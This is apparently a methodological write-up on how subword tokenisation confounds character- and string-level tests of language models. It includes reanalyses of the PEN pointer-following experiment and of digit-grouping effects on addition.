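| xcbrouw | [xcb, rouw] | Intact | Intact | 3.5 |
| levjspx | [lev, jspx] | Intact | Intact | 3.5 |

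Nine of the twelve units (75%) are intact, and four of the six strings have no broken unit. If the task is instead pointer-following, the units are the first two and last two letters of each string, and none is intact, even though the strings and tokens are the same. "Paywall", for example, begins with "pa", which is only part of the token "pay", and ends with "ll", which is only part of "wall". A claim that a set of strings "tokenises cleanly" is therefore meaningless unless the units are written down.

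Characters per token is the easiest of the three numbers to calculate and the least informative about units. The string with the highest value, "great", has no intact unit, and the one with the lowest, "tiktoken", has one. The number is still useful for noticing fragmentation. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters per token, so a set of items with a value near one or two consists mostly of fragments. Meister divides total characters by total tokens, as in the definition above, because averaging per-text values gives short texts too much weight. For the six strings, the totals give 42 / 12 = 3.5, while the average of the six values is about 3.8.

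Many test items can contain a broken unit even when nearly all units are intact. If each of an item's u units is intact with probability p, independently of the others, the whole item is intact with probability pᵘ. With p = 0.99, a list of five four-letter entries (10 units) is intact about 90% of the time, and a list of 50 such entries (100 units) about 37% of the time. Accuracy that falls as lists get longer could therefore reflect broken units as well as the length of the chain.

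Items of the same length can also differ in how the tokeniser cuts them. Meister measures this for numbers with the entropy of the splitting patterns:

H = −Σ (nₚ / N) log₂(nₚ / N)

Here N is the number of digit strings of a given length and nₚ is the number of them that the tokeniser cuts in pattern p. If it cuts them all the same way, H is 0. The formula also works for letters. If the tokeniser splits half of a test's four-letter items into two letters plus two and the other half into three plus one, H is 1 bit, and the test contains two kinds of item that look alike on the screen.

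When a tokeniser splits a string in an unexpected place, the experimenter can replay the merges to find out why. The description of tiktoken on PyPI, the Python package index, describes a teaching module that displays them. It also says that BPE tokenisers will "often" split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing". This is a fair account of the general tendency, but a particular tokeniser may split the word differently.

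### The tokens of the expected answer

The experimenter should also inspect the answer's tokens, encoding it together with the characters that will come before it, such as a space, a line break or an opening quotation mark. In some tasks the answer and the prompt have quite different tokens. Prabhakar and colleagues gave models words in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and asked for the original word. The answers were the words they had built from two tokens, but the prompt showed only the enciphered versions. With a shift of one, for example, "paywall" becomes "qbzxbmm". Each word appeared with all 25 possible shifts, and the tokeniser could cut each of the resulting strings differently, so building the words from two tokens controlled the tokenisation of the answer but not of the prompt.

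An experimenter cannot recover the tokens of a hosted model's answer from the number of output tokens billed. OpenAI states that this number covers everything the model generates, including hidden reasoning and tokens that mark the structure of the response. It can exceed the number of visible tokens even when the reported number of reasoning tokens is zero, by an amount that varies with the model and the shape of the response. Encoding the expected answer gives only its canonical tokens, and the model may have generated different ones.

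### Which developers publish their tokens

Open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss come with their tokenisers, since nobody could run the models without them. The hosted models of the three leading laboratories differ.

OpenAI offers the most ways to inspect tokens. Besides tiktoken, it has a web page that displays the tokens of any text and a service that counts the tokens in a complete request, documented with GPT-6.2 Astra as the example. The encoding of the newest models is less clear. Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.0*, an independent version of the library, lists o200k_base for models up to GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 models, it is safer to establish the encoding by comparing local token counts with the service's counts.

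Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* describes compute_tokens, a function that lists every token of a text prompt with its numeric ID. A more recent German version of the page, *Tokens auflisten und zählen*, applies it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google also supplies a tokeniser that runs locally but handles only text. *Class LocalTokenizer* describes it as experimental, and its support for future Gemini versions depends on the release of open tokenisers for them. Someone testing Gemini 4 should therefore confirm that compute_tokens and the local tokeniser accept that model.

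Google Cloud's page also shows why the experimenter should run the tokeniser instead of copying printed output. It gives two token lists for the sentence "What's the longest word in the English language?", both labelled Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lists contain the same eleven pieces of text but different token IDs, so "What" is 1841 in one and 3689 in the other. Two tokenisers must have produced them, so one list is probably left over from an older model.

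Anthropic provides only a token-counting service, which returns the total number of tokens but not the boundaries between them. It accepts a full request for any active Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2, and counts with that model's tokeniser.

Another company's tokeniser cannot replace the tested model's own. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many developers' models, used to return a tiktoken estimate when it could not get the developer's own count. LiteLLM's *Token Counting* explains that it now returns an error, and that for some models the estimate was very different from the correct count. If the count is wrong, the token boundaries must be wrong too, and they can be wrong even when the count is right.

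### Finding boundaries with a counter

A total is enough to settle some cases. The first step is to remove the overhead, because the service counts the wrapper around the message as well. If N(s) is the total that the service returns for a message containing only the string s, c(s) is the number of tokens in s, and k is the overhead, then

N(s) = k + c(s)

To find k, the experimenter can send three messages containing one, two and three copies of a short line. If the token totals are 10, 12 and 14, each copy adds two tokens and the overhead k is 8.

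The count c(s) is then enough to determine the split in two cases. If c(s) is 1, the whole string is a single token. If s consists of n plain English letters and c(s) is n, each letter is its own token, since a token here cannot be shorter than one letter. A count between 1 and n does not show where the cuts fall.

To test for a cut between two parts of a string, s₁ and s₂, the experimenter counts the parts separately and together:

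c(s₁s₂) = c(s₁) + c(s₂)

If the tokeniser cuts at the junction, the equation holds. In BPE, a cut there means that no merge crossed the junction, so the merges on each side were the same as they would have been without the other side. An unequal result therefore shows that the cut is missing, except in unusual cases where the tokeniser treats the start of a text specially.

Two strings can have the same total number of tokens separately as they do joined, even when no token boundary falls between them in the joined string. The Llama 3.1 tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so "12" and "34" are one token each and "1234" is two tokens, [123, 4]. The counts match, but the boundary falls after the 3, not after the 2. The same can happen with letters. If a BPE tokeniser splits "abc" into [a, bc] but keeps "ab" whole, "ab" and "c" are one token each and "abc" is two, but the boundary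 in "abc" falls after the a.

Testing every possible junction makes the method much stronger. A real cut always passes, and a string with c(s) tokens has c(s) − 1 cuts, so if only c(s) − 1 junctions pass, they are the cuts.

Suppose a service gives two tokens for "kqbc", so there is one cut to find among three possible places. The counts below are invented.

| Possible cut | Tokens in the two parts | Sum | Result |
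|---|---|---|---|
| k, qbc | 1 and 2 | 3 | Ruled out |
| kq, bc | 1 and 1 | 2 | Passes |
| kqb, c | 2 and 1 | 3 | Ruled out |

Only one junction passes, so the tokens must be [kq, bc]. For "1234" under the Llama tokeniser, all three junctions would pass, and the experimenter would know only that the single cut is at one of them. Such strings are better left out of an experiment on a closed model.

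The test takes seven requests for a four-letter string: one for the whole string, three for its beginnings and three for its endings. A thousand strings need 7,000 requests. Anthropic does not charge for counting tokens and allows 5,000 requests a minute on its lowest usage tier, so testing all thousand strings takes less than two minutes.

The experimenter should put the same fixed line of text before every part, so that the start of the message affects all counts equally, and should also count the full strings in the positions they will have in the real prompt. The counts may still be slightly inexact. In May 2026, Anthropic described its count as an estimate that could differ slightly from the number of tokens used and could include tokens added by its own systems. Subtracting the overhead removes a constant addition, but one that changed between requests would look like a token boundary.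 Counting some strings again on another day would reveal such changes.

### Filtering to single-token units

The simplest remedy is to use only units that the tokeniser keeps whole. If the tokeniser is public, a program can encode every candidate in its place in the prompt and discard any that does not become exactly one token. There are 676 pairs of lower-case letters, so an experimenter can check them all at both the start and the end of an item.

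A smaller share of longer strings are single tokens. There are 456,976 possible strings of four lower-case letters. The Gemma 3 vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so it could include at most 57% of them, and the real share is lower because most entries are other things.

The filter also selects mostly common words and common parts of words, because BPE keeps common strings whole. Accuracy on these strings may be higher than on the rejected ones for reasons unrelated to token boundaries. The result then describes accuracy on common strings, and the experimenter should report how many candidates the filter removed.

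Filtering units before building the items is better than building the items and discarding the broken ones. In the example with p = 0.99, discarding would remove about 10% of the five-item lists and about 63% of the 50-item lists, so the remaining long lists would be more heavily selected than the remaining short ones.

### Forcing a cut with an extra character

Some characters make the tokeniser split the text at a known place. A digit between letters usually does this, because pretokenisation patterns keep letters and digits apart. Thomm and colleagues used a digit this way in the pointer-following experiment described in the next section.

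Punctuation is less reliable. The pattern in GPT-4's tokeniser allows one punctuation mark or space to join the letters that follow it. When a hyphen separates two groups of letters, the tokeniser therefore always cuts before the hyphen but may put the hyphen and the second group in one token.

A forced cut on each side of a unit stops it from merging with its neighbours, but the unit itself can still be split, as when "bc" between two digits becomes [b, c]. The unit also needs to be in the vocabulary. In tiktoken, a pair of letters that has its own vocabulary entry and stands between two digits always stays one token. An experimenter can apply these two conditions as a rule for every item, whereas filtering would require checking each one.

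The extra characters have drawbacks. They lengthen the prompt, make the text less like the training data, and show the model where the units begin and end, which is information missing from the original task. Putting spaces between all the letters is a more drastic version of the same fix.

### Building strings from known tokens

Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy on ciphers depends on how common the answer is as a word. To keep word length and token count from confounding the comparison, they used only seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into exactly two tokens. They found candidates by joining three-letter tokens that can begin a word with four-letter tokens that can continue one.

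They then used GPT-2 to calculate how probable each word was in the sentence 'The word is "…"' and sorted the words into five groups from most to least probable. After they removed inappropriate words by hand, each group had 150. The most probable included "mariner" and "paywall". The least probable were nonsense such as "xcbrouw", which combines fragments of computer code and other languages from the vocabulary.

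GPT-4's accuracy was 70% when the answers were probable words and 26% when they were improbable, although every answer had seven letters and two tokens. The model was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could carry out the shifts. Replacing ordinary words with meaningless strings to remove a tokenisation problem can therefore lower accuracy a great deal because the strings are improbable, even if their tokens are well placed. Constructed strings should at least be similarly probable across the conditions of the experiment.

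If two tokens are joined into one string, the tokeniser may not split it at the join, because a merge across the join may come earlier in the order of the rules, as in the "abc" example. The string can still encode to two tokens when this happens, so the experimenter should encode each finished string and look at the tokens.

### Exchanging one token for another

Another method is to replace tokens in ordinary text, as *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did by swapping some of the tokens in labelled examples for unrelated ones. In one condition, each token always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the code from the examples. In the other, the replacement was random each time, so there was no code to learn. Given 20 labelled product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified reviews as positive or negative 72.3% of the time with the consistent code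 and 64.7% with random replacements. Both conditions replaced the same set of tokens, so the gap is evidence that the model learned something about the code.

Fang and colleagues restricted the swaps in ways that are useful for other experiments. They swapped tokens that begin with a space only with one another, and did the same for tokens without a space. In Llama 3.1, for example, "is" is token 285 and "is" with a space in front is token 374, so they belong to different sets. A swap between the sets would add or remove spaces, running words together or breaking them apart. The team also sorted the tokens into ten groups of similar frequency and swapped only within a group, so that common tokens did not turn into rare ones. They did not swap punctuation or special tokens.

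In one of their examples, the tokeniser had split "n't" and the name "nolan" so that both began with the token "n" with a space in front. The code replaced that token with "implemented", also with a space in front, and the two words became "implementedecture" and "implementedolan". The spaces and the number of tokens are unchanged, but "nolan" is now part substitute and part original. Exchanging tokens preserves the division into tokens but not the words, so it suits tasks whose units are tokens better than tasks on letters.

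The frequency groups are only approximate because Fang and colleagues did not have the models' training data and counted tokens in Wikipedia instead. An experimenter can give an open model the exchanged token numbers directly, but a hosted model usually receives text, and its tokeniser may split "implementedecture" into different tokens. Before sending the text, the experimenter needs to encode it again and compare the result with the intended tokens.

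### Random strings and plainer notation

Random letters remove meaning and most familiarity, which is why SyntaxBench, a benchmark discussed later, uses them. Two random strings of the same length can have different numbers of tokens, so matching strings by length is not enough. The experimenter can draw strings at random, encode each one, and keep only those with the required split, such as two tokens of two letters each. The kept strings are not a random sample of all strings, since they contain only letter groups in the vocabulary, but every condition can draw from the same pool.

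Changing the notation is sometimes enough to fix a tokenisation problem. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote worked solutions to logic puzzles to train a model whose tokeniser broke symbols such as ⊕ and ≠ into rare multi-byte tokens. Patel wrote "XOR" and "!=" instead and kept all the text in ASCII. This works when the symbol is only a way of writing an operation, but not when the test is about the characters themselves.

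### Items that are clean for one model only

All of these methods produce strings that suit a particular tokeniser. Prabhakar and colleagues also tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on the words they had built for GPT-4, and accuracy followed similar trends in all three models. But the words are guaranteed to be two tokens long only for GPT-4, so they control for tokenisation less well in the other two models.

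When comparing several models, an experimenter can keep only the strings that are clean for all of them. The comparison is then fair because every model gets the same items, but each added tokeniser shrinks the set and skews it further towards common strings. Choosing a separate set for each model avoids the shrinkage, but a difference between two models may then come from the items. A third option is to give every model all the strings and record which units each tokeniser leaves intact. The experimenter can then compare accuracy on intact and broken units within each model. Strings that are clean for one model and broken for another are also useful, because their letters, length and meaning are the same in both cases.

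The stored record should include the encoding name, the library version, the date and the tokens themselves, because a new model version can come with a new tokeniser.

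## A pointer-following experiment and its tokenisation controls

Thomm, Terzic and colleagues (2024) used several of these methods together in a pointer-following experiment, reported in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning Algorithmic Compositions*. They tested whether language models can combine simple operations, such as copying a word or finding a match, into a longer procedure. They gave the task to two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro, and trained small models on it from scratch. The hosted models failed almost completely, and Thomm and colleagues ran control conditions to check that tokenisation was not the cause.

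GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro date from 2023, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The controls are still useful, because anyone who gives a character task to a hosted model faces the same choices.

### The PEN task

The task is called Pointer Execution's Neighbour (PEN). Each item is a list of words. The first two words have two letters each, and every other word has two letters, a digit and two more letters, as in "gn4ap". The solver starts at the first word and writes down the word to its right. The solver then moves to the word that begins with the last two letters of the current word, writes down the word to its right, and repeats this step until no word begins with the required letters.

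Here is a short invented list:

ab xy cd5ef xy7lu gh1jk xy4lu ab2cd lu3ra

| Current word | Neighbour to write down | Letters to match | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | xy | ab | ab2cd |
| ab2cd | lu3ra | cd | cd5ef |
| cd5ef | xy7lu | ef | None, so stop |

The answer is "xy lu3ra xy7lu". A model that writes only the answer has to find its place again at every word. After writing "lu3ra", it must go left to "ab2cd", match "cd" to find "cd5ef", and go right to "xy7lu".

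The task also contains what Thomm and colleagues call attention traps. The neighbours form their own chain, which in this list runs from "xy" to "xy7lu" to "lu3ra". Nearly all of them have a double elsewhere that differs only in the digit, such as "xy4lu" for "xy7lu". A solver who wrongly matches from "xy", the word just written, finds two words that fit, and both are wrong.

The real lists are much longer. One printed prompt contains eight solved examples, which need between 10 and 15 matches each. The first has 62 words and needs 13 matches.

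### What the hosted models scored

Thomm and colleagues tried eight prompts and measured the results in several ways. Task accuracy is the share of lists with a completely correct answer. Match accuracy is the share of steps in which the model went correctly from the last word it had written to the next, even if that last word was wrong. An early mistake therefore makes the answer count as wrong in task accuracy, but later steps can still count as correct in match accuracy.

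| Prompt | GPT-4, match accuracy | GPT-4, task accuracy | Gemini-Pro, match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| With a description of the task | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Worked examples that show each step | 23% | 0% | 12% |
| Worked examples that find the whole chain first, then the neighbours | 14% | 0% | 33% |
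| Worked examples that show each step, traps removed | 39% | 0% | 8% |
| Request to recall similar problems first | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Code interpreter | 41% | 19% | Not tested |

Gemini-Pro's task accuracy was 0% in every setting. GPT-4 solved lists only when it could use the code interpreter, a tool that lets it write a Python program, run it and read the result.

In the prompts without the interpreter, at most 5% of the words in GPT-4's answers were not on the list, compared with up to 40% for Gemini-Pro, so GPT-4 could copy the words. When it made a mistake, it usually chose the wrong word from the list. This could happen if it was unable to compare the letter pairs, or if it was able to compare them but lost its place.

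### The controls

Thomm and colleagues put a digit in the middle of each word so that the tokeniser would separate the two letter pairs. They ran the lists through tiktoken and found that it split every sample on both sides of the digit. They write the result as [LL, N, LL], where L is a letter and N a digit, but the tokeniser also split 13.2% of the letter pairs, such as "bq" into [b, q]. That is 89 of the 676 possible pairs if they counted each pair once.

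They then made lists without the split pairs to test whether the pairs mattered. GPT-4's task accuracy with the code interpreter fell from 19% to 5%. If the split pairs had been lowering accuracy, removing them should have raised it.

In another control, they replaced the letter pairs with three-letter English words, still joined by a digit. They started with a Scrabble list of 1,338 such words and kept the 707 that GPT-4's tokeniser encodes as a single token.

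| Prompt | Match accuracy, letter pairs | Match accuracy, English words | Task accuracy, letter pairs | Task accuracy, English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples that show each step | 23% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, traps removed | 39% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Code interpreter | 41% | 10% | 19% | 5% |

They also tried other ways of writing the words, such as "gn-4-ap", and found that accuracy was always lower than with "gn4ap".

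These checks don't cover Gemini-Pro. Thomm and colleagues could not find an open tokeniser for it, and Google's token counter gave little information about token boundaries. The English words that were single tokens for GPT-4 may have been several tokens for Gemini-Pro. Comparing a whole word's token count with the counts for its parts, as described above for Claude, might have located some of the boundaries.

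### How much the split pairs could explain

Thomm and colleagues designed the controls to ensure that tokenisation played no role in the results. Readers can check part of that claim directly against the published numbers.

Suppose GPT-4 fails every match on a split pair and gets every other match right. If 13.2% of pairs are split, independently of one another, a chain of k matches contains no split pair with probability 0.868ᵏ. This is 24% for ten matches, 16% for 13 and 12% for 15. So between 76% and 88% of the lists would contain at least one split pair on the path to the answer, which is a serious flaw in a test of reasoning. But GPT-4 would still have solved the other 12% to 24%, and without the code interpreter it solved none. If the true rate were 16%, the chance of no correct answers in even 20 lists would be 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. Split pairs were therefore not the only cause of the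 failure.

Match accuracy gives a limit on how much they contributed. If GPT-4 fails on every split pair, all its correct steps come from the other 86.8% of pairs, so its accuracy on those is the overall figure divided by 0.868. With worked examples that show each step, this gives

0.23 / 0.868 = 0.265

Removing the split pairs would then raise match accuracy from 23% to at most about 26.5%. This assumes that split pairs do not also make the intact pairs harder to match, for instance by adding stray single letters to the list. Even if they do to some extent, they would not explain most of GPT-4's errors.

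### Why removing the split pairs was a weak test

This calculation is better evidence about split pairs than the test Thomm and colleagues ran to settle the matter, because their test used the code interpreter. GPT-4 copied the list into a program and Python found the matches by comparing characters, so the matching step did not depend on whether "bq" reached the model as one token or two.

A split pair could still have caused a copying error, but Thomm and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen answers and found that GPT-4 had copied the list correctly in all of them. The errors were in the programs, some of which looped endlessly. Removing the split pairs therefore addressed a problem that GPT-4 did not have in this setting, and the result would probably have been much the same even if tokenisation were the main obstacle for GPT-4 without Python.

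The results for English words have the same weakness. With the code interpreter, match accuracy fell from 41% to 10%. Python compares "cat" with "cat" as easily as "bq" with "bq", so tokenisation is unlikely to explain the fall. Either GPT-4 wrote worse programs for these lists, or the scores vary a lot by chance.

GPT-4 has to do the matching itself only in the prompts without Python, and there its task accuracy was 0% from the start. This is a floor effect, meaning that accuracy cannot fall any further even if a change makes things worse. On PEN, accuracy is also unlikely to rise noticeably if a change helps, because an answer is correct only if every step is. If GPT-4 gets each step right with probability 0.23, it completes ten in a row about four times in ten million. If a control doubled the probability to 0.46, it would do so about four times in 10,000. Any test of ordinary size would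 give 0% in both cases.

Match accuracy does not have this problem, since it reflects each step. With English words, it was 4 points higher when the prompt showed each step, and 10 points lower when Thomm and colleagues also removed the traps. These are the most relevant comparisons in the study, and they show no consistent benefit from single-token units. They also change more than the tokens, since English words are familiar and have meanings, which may help or distract a model. For the lists without split pairs, Thomm and colleagues report only task accuracy with the code interpreter.

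### The space before each word

The controls did not remove another tokenisation problem, the space-marked units described earlier. A copy of the tiktoken source code on Glama, a software directory, shows the pattern GPT-4's tokeniser uses to cut text before merging. In a PEN list, the word "gn4ap" follows a space, so the pattern cuts it into "gn" with the space attached, "4" and "ap".

To go from "gn4ap" to "ap2ys", GPT-4 therefore has to match "ap" with " ap". The version with a leading space is a different token, or several tokens if the vocabulary has no such entry. This is true of almost every match in the task. The exception is the match from the first word of the list, which has no digit and follows a space in the prompt, so the same token can begin both words.

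Thomm and colleagues write that the beginnings and ends of words form separate tokens, so that attention can find the match. Having separate tokens is not enough when the two copies of a pair are different tokens.

Writing out the steps does not remove the difference. The worked examples put the letters to look for in quotation marks, as in 'starts with "ug"'. The tokeniser's splitting pattern groups the space with the opening quotation mark, so the token for "ug" has no space. It matches the "ug" at the end of a word in the list, but not the one at the start of the word the model needs to find.

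Neither control dealt with this, because lists without split pairs and lists of English words both still have a space before each word. The English words offer indirect evidence, though. Training has probably taught GPT-4 that "cat" with and without a space are the same word, but may have taught it little about "gn". If the space were the main obstacle, match accuracy should have risen clearly with English words, and it did not.

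The space also affects the 24% figure. Thomm and colleagues do not state whether they counted the split pairs with a space in front, and their example, "bq", has no space. If they counted only pairs without a space, some of the pairs they treated as whole may be split at the start of a word. The share of fully intact chains would then be below 24%.

The failure of "gn-4-ap" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The second hyphen can share a token with the last pair, so this notation gives worse tokens than "gn4ap". It also looks different, so the lower accuracy could come from either the tokens or the appearance.

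### How many lists

Thomm and colleagues do not state how many lists they gave the hosted models, and they state in the paper's checklist that they report no error bars. The 20 answers they read were a random selection from the code-interpreter results, so that condition probably had more than 20 lists.

The fall from 19% to 5% is easier to judge with an interval. For n lists in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

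√[(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.95) / n] ≈ 0.45 / √n

and the 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 25 lists per condition, the true change could be anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 4. With 100 lists, it would be a fall of between 5 and 23 points. The interval excludes zero only if each condition had about 40 lists or more, so the data may not show that removing the split pairs did any harm. They leave little room for a large benefit at either size, but Python was doing the matching, so a benefit was unlikely in any case.

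### Models that read single characters

In a separate experiment, Thomm and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter models with the Llama architecture from scratch. To avoid ambiguities about token boundaries, they used a tokeniser that makes every character its own token. A pair such as "bq" is then always two tokens, and because the space is also its own token, the pair is tokenised the same way at the start and end of a word.

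They also trained the models on three simpler tasks that contain the parts of PEN: copying words, copying them in reverse order, and following the chain while writing down the chain itself instead of the neighbours. The models learned these almost perfectly from 20,000, 20,000 and 60,000 examples respectively, or 100,000 in all, which is far fewer than PEN needed.

| PEN examples in training | Task accuracy, with the simpler tasks | Task accuracy, PEN alone |
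|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | Not tested |
| 300,000 | Not tested | 0% |
| 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| 750,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |

Thomm and colleagues conclude that PEN needs about ten times as much data as its parts combined, and that training on the parts hardly helps. The factor of ten depends on the accuracy required and on which examples are counted. Accuracy on PEN was already 93% at five times the data. The training mix also included 100,000 examples of a fourth task, in which the model writes both the chain and the neighbours, and counting those doubles the total for the parts. By any of these counts, PEN took several times as much data as its parts.

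Subword tokens cannot be the reason, since these models had none. Another result suggests that the difficulty lies in combining the steps. A smaller model with 28 million parameters reached 98% with only 300,000 examples when its training also rewarded it for working out the two intermediate words, which are the last word written and the word to its left.

This arm is good evidence that PEN is hard to learn for reasons unrelated to token boundaries, but it does not show why GPT-4 failed. The small models learned the task from hundreds of thousands of examples, while GPT-4 had at most 32 in its prompt and was trained on ordinary text in subword tokens. Token boundaries could have made a hard task harder for GPT-4, and testing a model without them cannot measure by how much. The best small model solved 98% of the lists, so a transformer can learn to match pairs that are always split if it is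 trained on enough examples.

### Later models

Thomm and colleagues also tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It solved 0% of the lists when given only solved examples, 70% when given a description of the task and asked to reason step by step, and 85% with worked examples that find the whole chain first.

The tokeniser had also changed. A copy of tiktoken's model list kept by GeneNetwork, a genetics research project, assigns o200k_base to models whose names begin with "o1-" and cl100k_base to GPT-4. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview could in principle be due to better tokens, better reasoning, or both.

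OpenAI lists o200k_base for both GPT-4o and o1-preview, so the two models receive the same tokens for the same text. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024), a later study that reused PEN, reports that none of the models it tested, including GPT-4o, solved the task. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the contrast with o1-preview's success suggests that o200k_base's tokens neither guarantee nor prevent success on PEN. A model that reasons at length may also get around a bad token boundary by writing the letters out, so o1-preview's success does not prove that the boundaries were harmless for GPT-4o.

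When given the description and asked to reason, o1-preview got 86% of the steps right. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed a chain of ten matches only about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰), but it solved 70% of the lists. The errors must have been concentrated in a minority of lists, as they would be if the model occasionally misunderstood the task or lost track of the chain. Split pairs would instead occur in most lists, unless the newer tokeniser splits far fewer pairs.

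Match accuracy also misses some errors. With worked examples, o1-preview's match accuracy was 100%, but 15% of its answers were wrong. An answer can be wrong even when every step is correct, for example if it begins at the wrong word. Experimenters should report both match accuracy and task accuracy.

### Better controls for the same task

A stronger version of the experiment would start with a baseline accuracy that can rise or fall. A model like GPT-4 would need shorter chains without traps, so that it solves some of the lists but not all. A model like o1-preview, which was nearly perfect on individual steps, would need longer chains. The main conditions should exclude Python, but a separate condition with Python would show whether the model can copy the list correctly.

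The next step is to encode the whole prompt with the model's own tokeniser and record, for every match, whether the pair is split and whether its two copies are the same token. The experimenter can then compare match accuracy on split and unsplit pairs within the same answers. This is much more sensitive than removing the split pairs from the lists. If GPT-4 failed on every split pair and got 26.5% of the others right, the two accuracies would be 0% and 26.5%. Removing the split pairs would only raise the average from 23% to 26.5%, and detecting a change that small takes about 2,400 matches per condition, or some 200 lists of twelve.

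New lists can then test each token problem by itself:

- **Split pairs.** Some lists use only pairs that the tokeniser keeps whole, and others use only split pairs on the path to the answer. The words that belong to neither the path nor its neighbours need split pairs too, or the tokens would reveal the path. A 62-word list takes about thirty such pairs, and GPT-4's tokeniser splits roughly 89.
- **Spaces.** A fixed digit in front of every word, as in "0gn4ap", removes the difference between the start and the end of a word. Under the published pattern, the space then stands alone, and "gn" and "ap" both follow a digit, so a pair has the same tokens in both places.
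- **Both together.** Lists with the extra digit and only whole pairs give the model one identical token at each end of every match, which is the condition that Thomm and colleagues intended to create.

The three notations give the following tokens if the vocabulary contains every piece, with an underscore for a space:

| Notation | Tokens | Pair at the start | Pair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| gn4ap | [_gn, 4, ap] | Has a space | Plain |
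| gn-4-ap | [_gn, -, 4, -ap] | Has a space | Has a hyphen |
| 0gn4ap | [_, 0, gn, 4, ap] | Plain | Plain |

Because the extra digit could lower accuracy, the experiment also needs a version with the digit at the end of each word, as in "gn4ap0". This version has the same number of characters but keeps the space attached to the first pair. If accuracy is higher with "0gn4ap" than with "gn4ap0", the attached space is a likely cause of the difference.

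All versions should keep the same list structure, chain length and word order and change only the letter pairs or the notation, so that a paired test can compare them. The experimenter should also report the number of lists and an interval for each score.

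## Adding separators and testing the basic string operation alone

Thomm and colleagues moved the token boundaries in their lists by putting a digit between two pairs of letters. An experimenter can do the same to almost any test item by inserting spaces, commas or other marks where the task needs a token boundary, then comparing accuracy with and without them. This also works on hosted models, because it changes only the input text. A companion control leaves the strings unchanged and asks the model to perform only the basic operation, such as spelling a string or finding the word that begins with "bc".

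### Choosing a separator and checking the tokens

The effect of a separator depends on the tokeniser. Suppose the task is to count the a's in "abba". The table shows how GPT-4's pretokenisation pattern splits four versions of the string, each starting on a new line, before any merging. An underscore stands for a space and ↵ for a line break.

| Written as | Pieces before merging | Effect on the letters |
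|---|---|---|
| abba | [abba] | Any neighbours may merge |
| a b b a | [a, _b, _b, _a] | Separate, but the two a's differ |
| a-b-b-a | [a, -b, -b, -a] | Separate, but a hyphen may share a letter's token |
| One letter per line | [a, ↵, b, ↵, b, ↵, a] | Separate, and the two a's are the same |

When spaces separate the letters, a model that counts a's has to treat two different tokens as the same letter. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, compared the tokenisers of several models and found that a single separator regularly formed one token with the letter next to it. The first letter of a string was its own token for Grok, xAI's model, but shared a token with the opening quotation mark for GPT-4o mini.

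The procedure therefore needs a check after the separators go in:

1. Write down the task units and encode the original prompt.
2. Insert the separator at the edges of every unit, in the solved examples as well as the test item, and decide whether the answer should contain separators too.
3. Encode the new prompt, recalculate the share of intact units, and list the tokens that each unit receives in each place.
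4. Run both versions on the same items and compare them item by item.

If the third step shows that the units are still broken, the experiment compares two tokenisations that both break them, so finding no difference means little. For a model without a public tokeniser, the counting method described earlier can test both the separated and the plain strings.

### Commas in long addition

Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* is a good example of this control, though the models it tests on addition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023. Both models use a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes [830, 208, 0]. Singh and Strouse could send only text to the models, so they changed the grouping by inserting a comma every three digits from the right. No token in the vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, so the digits of 8,302,080 are split into 8, 302 and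 080.

The test had 90 problems, ten for each pairing of seven-, eight- and nine-digit numbers, which all have three groups of digits. Each prompt contained eight solved examples in the same format as the question.

| Model | Plain digits | Commas from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 went from solving 68 problems to 88, and GPT-4 from 76 to 89. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 13 to 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 7 to 22 for GPT-4, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

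People often write large numbers with commas, so familiarity could explain the result. Singh and Strouse therefore replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash, as in 8#302#080. The choice of symbol had little effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy compared with the direction of grouping.

The commas also add tokens, and a model does a full round of computation for every token, so the extra computation might have improved accuracy. To test this, Singh and Strouse put commas where the tokeniser already cuts, as in 830,208,0, which gives the same number of tokens as the commas from the right. They also tried plain digits with one or two extra spaces on each side of the plus and equals signs, which raised the length of the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 and 240, compared with 247 for the commas from the right. Neither change brought accuracy up to the level of the commas from the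 right.

Placing commas from the left often lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of such numbers, apparently to repair them. These numbers look wrong to anyone used to ordinary commas, so this control keeps the length and the cuts but makes the text stranger. The other symbols gave similarly poor results when they grouped digits from the left, so the cleanest comparison is between 8#302#080 and 830#208#0, which have the same symbol and length. They still differ in familiarity, because people group digits from the right whatever symbol they use.

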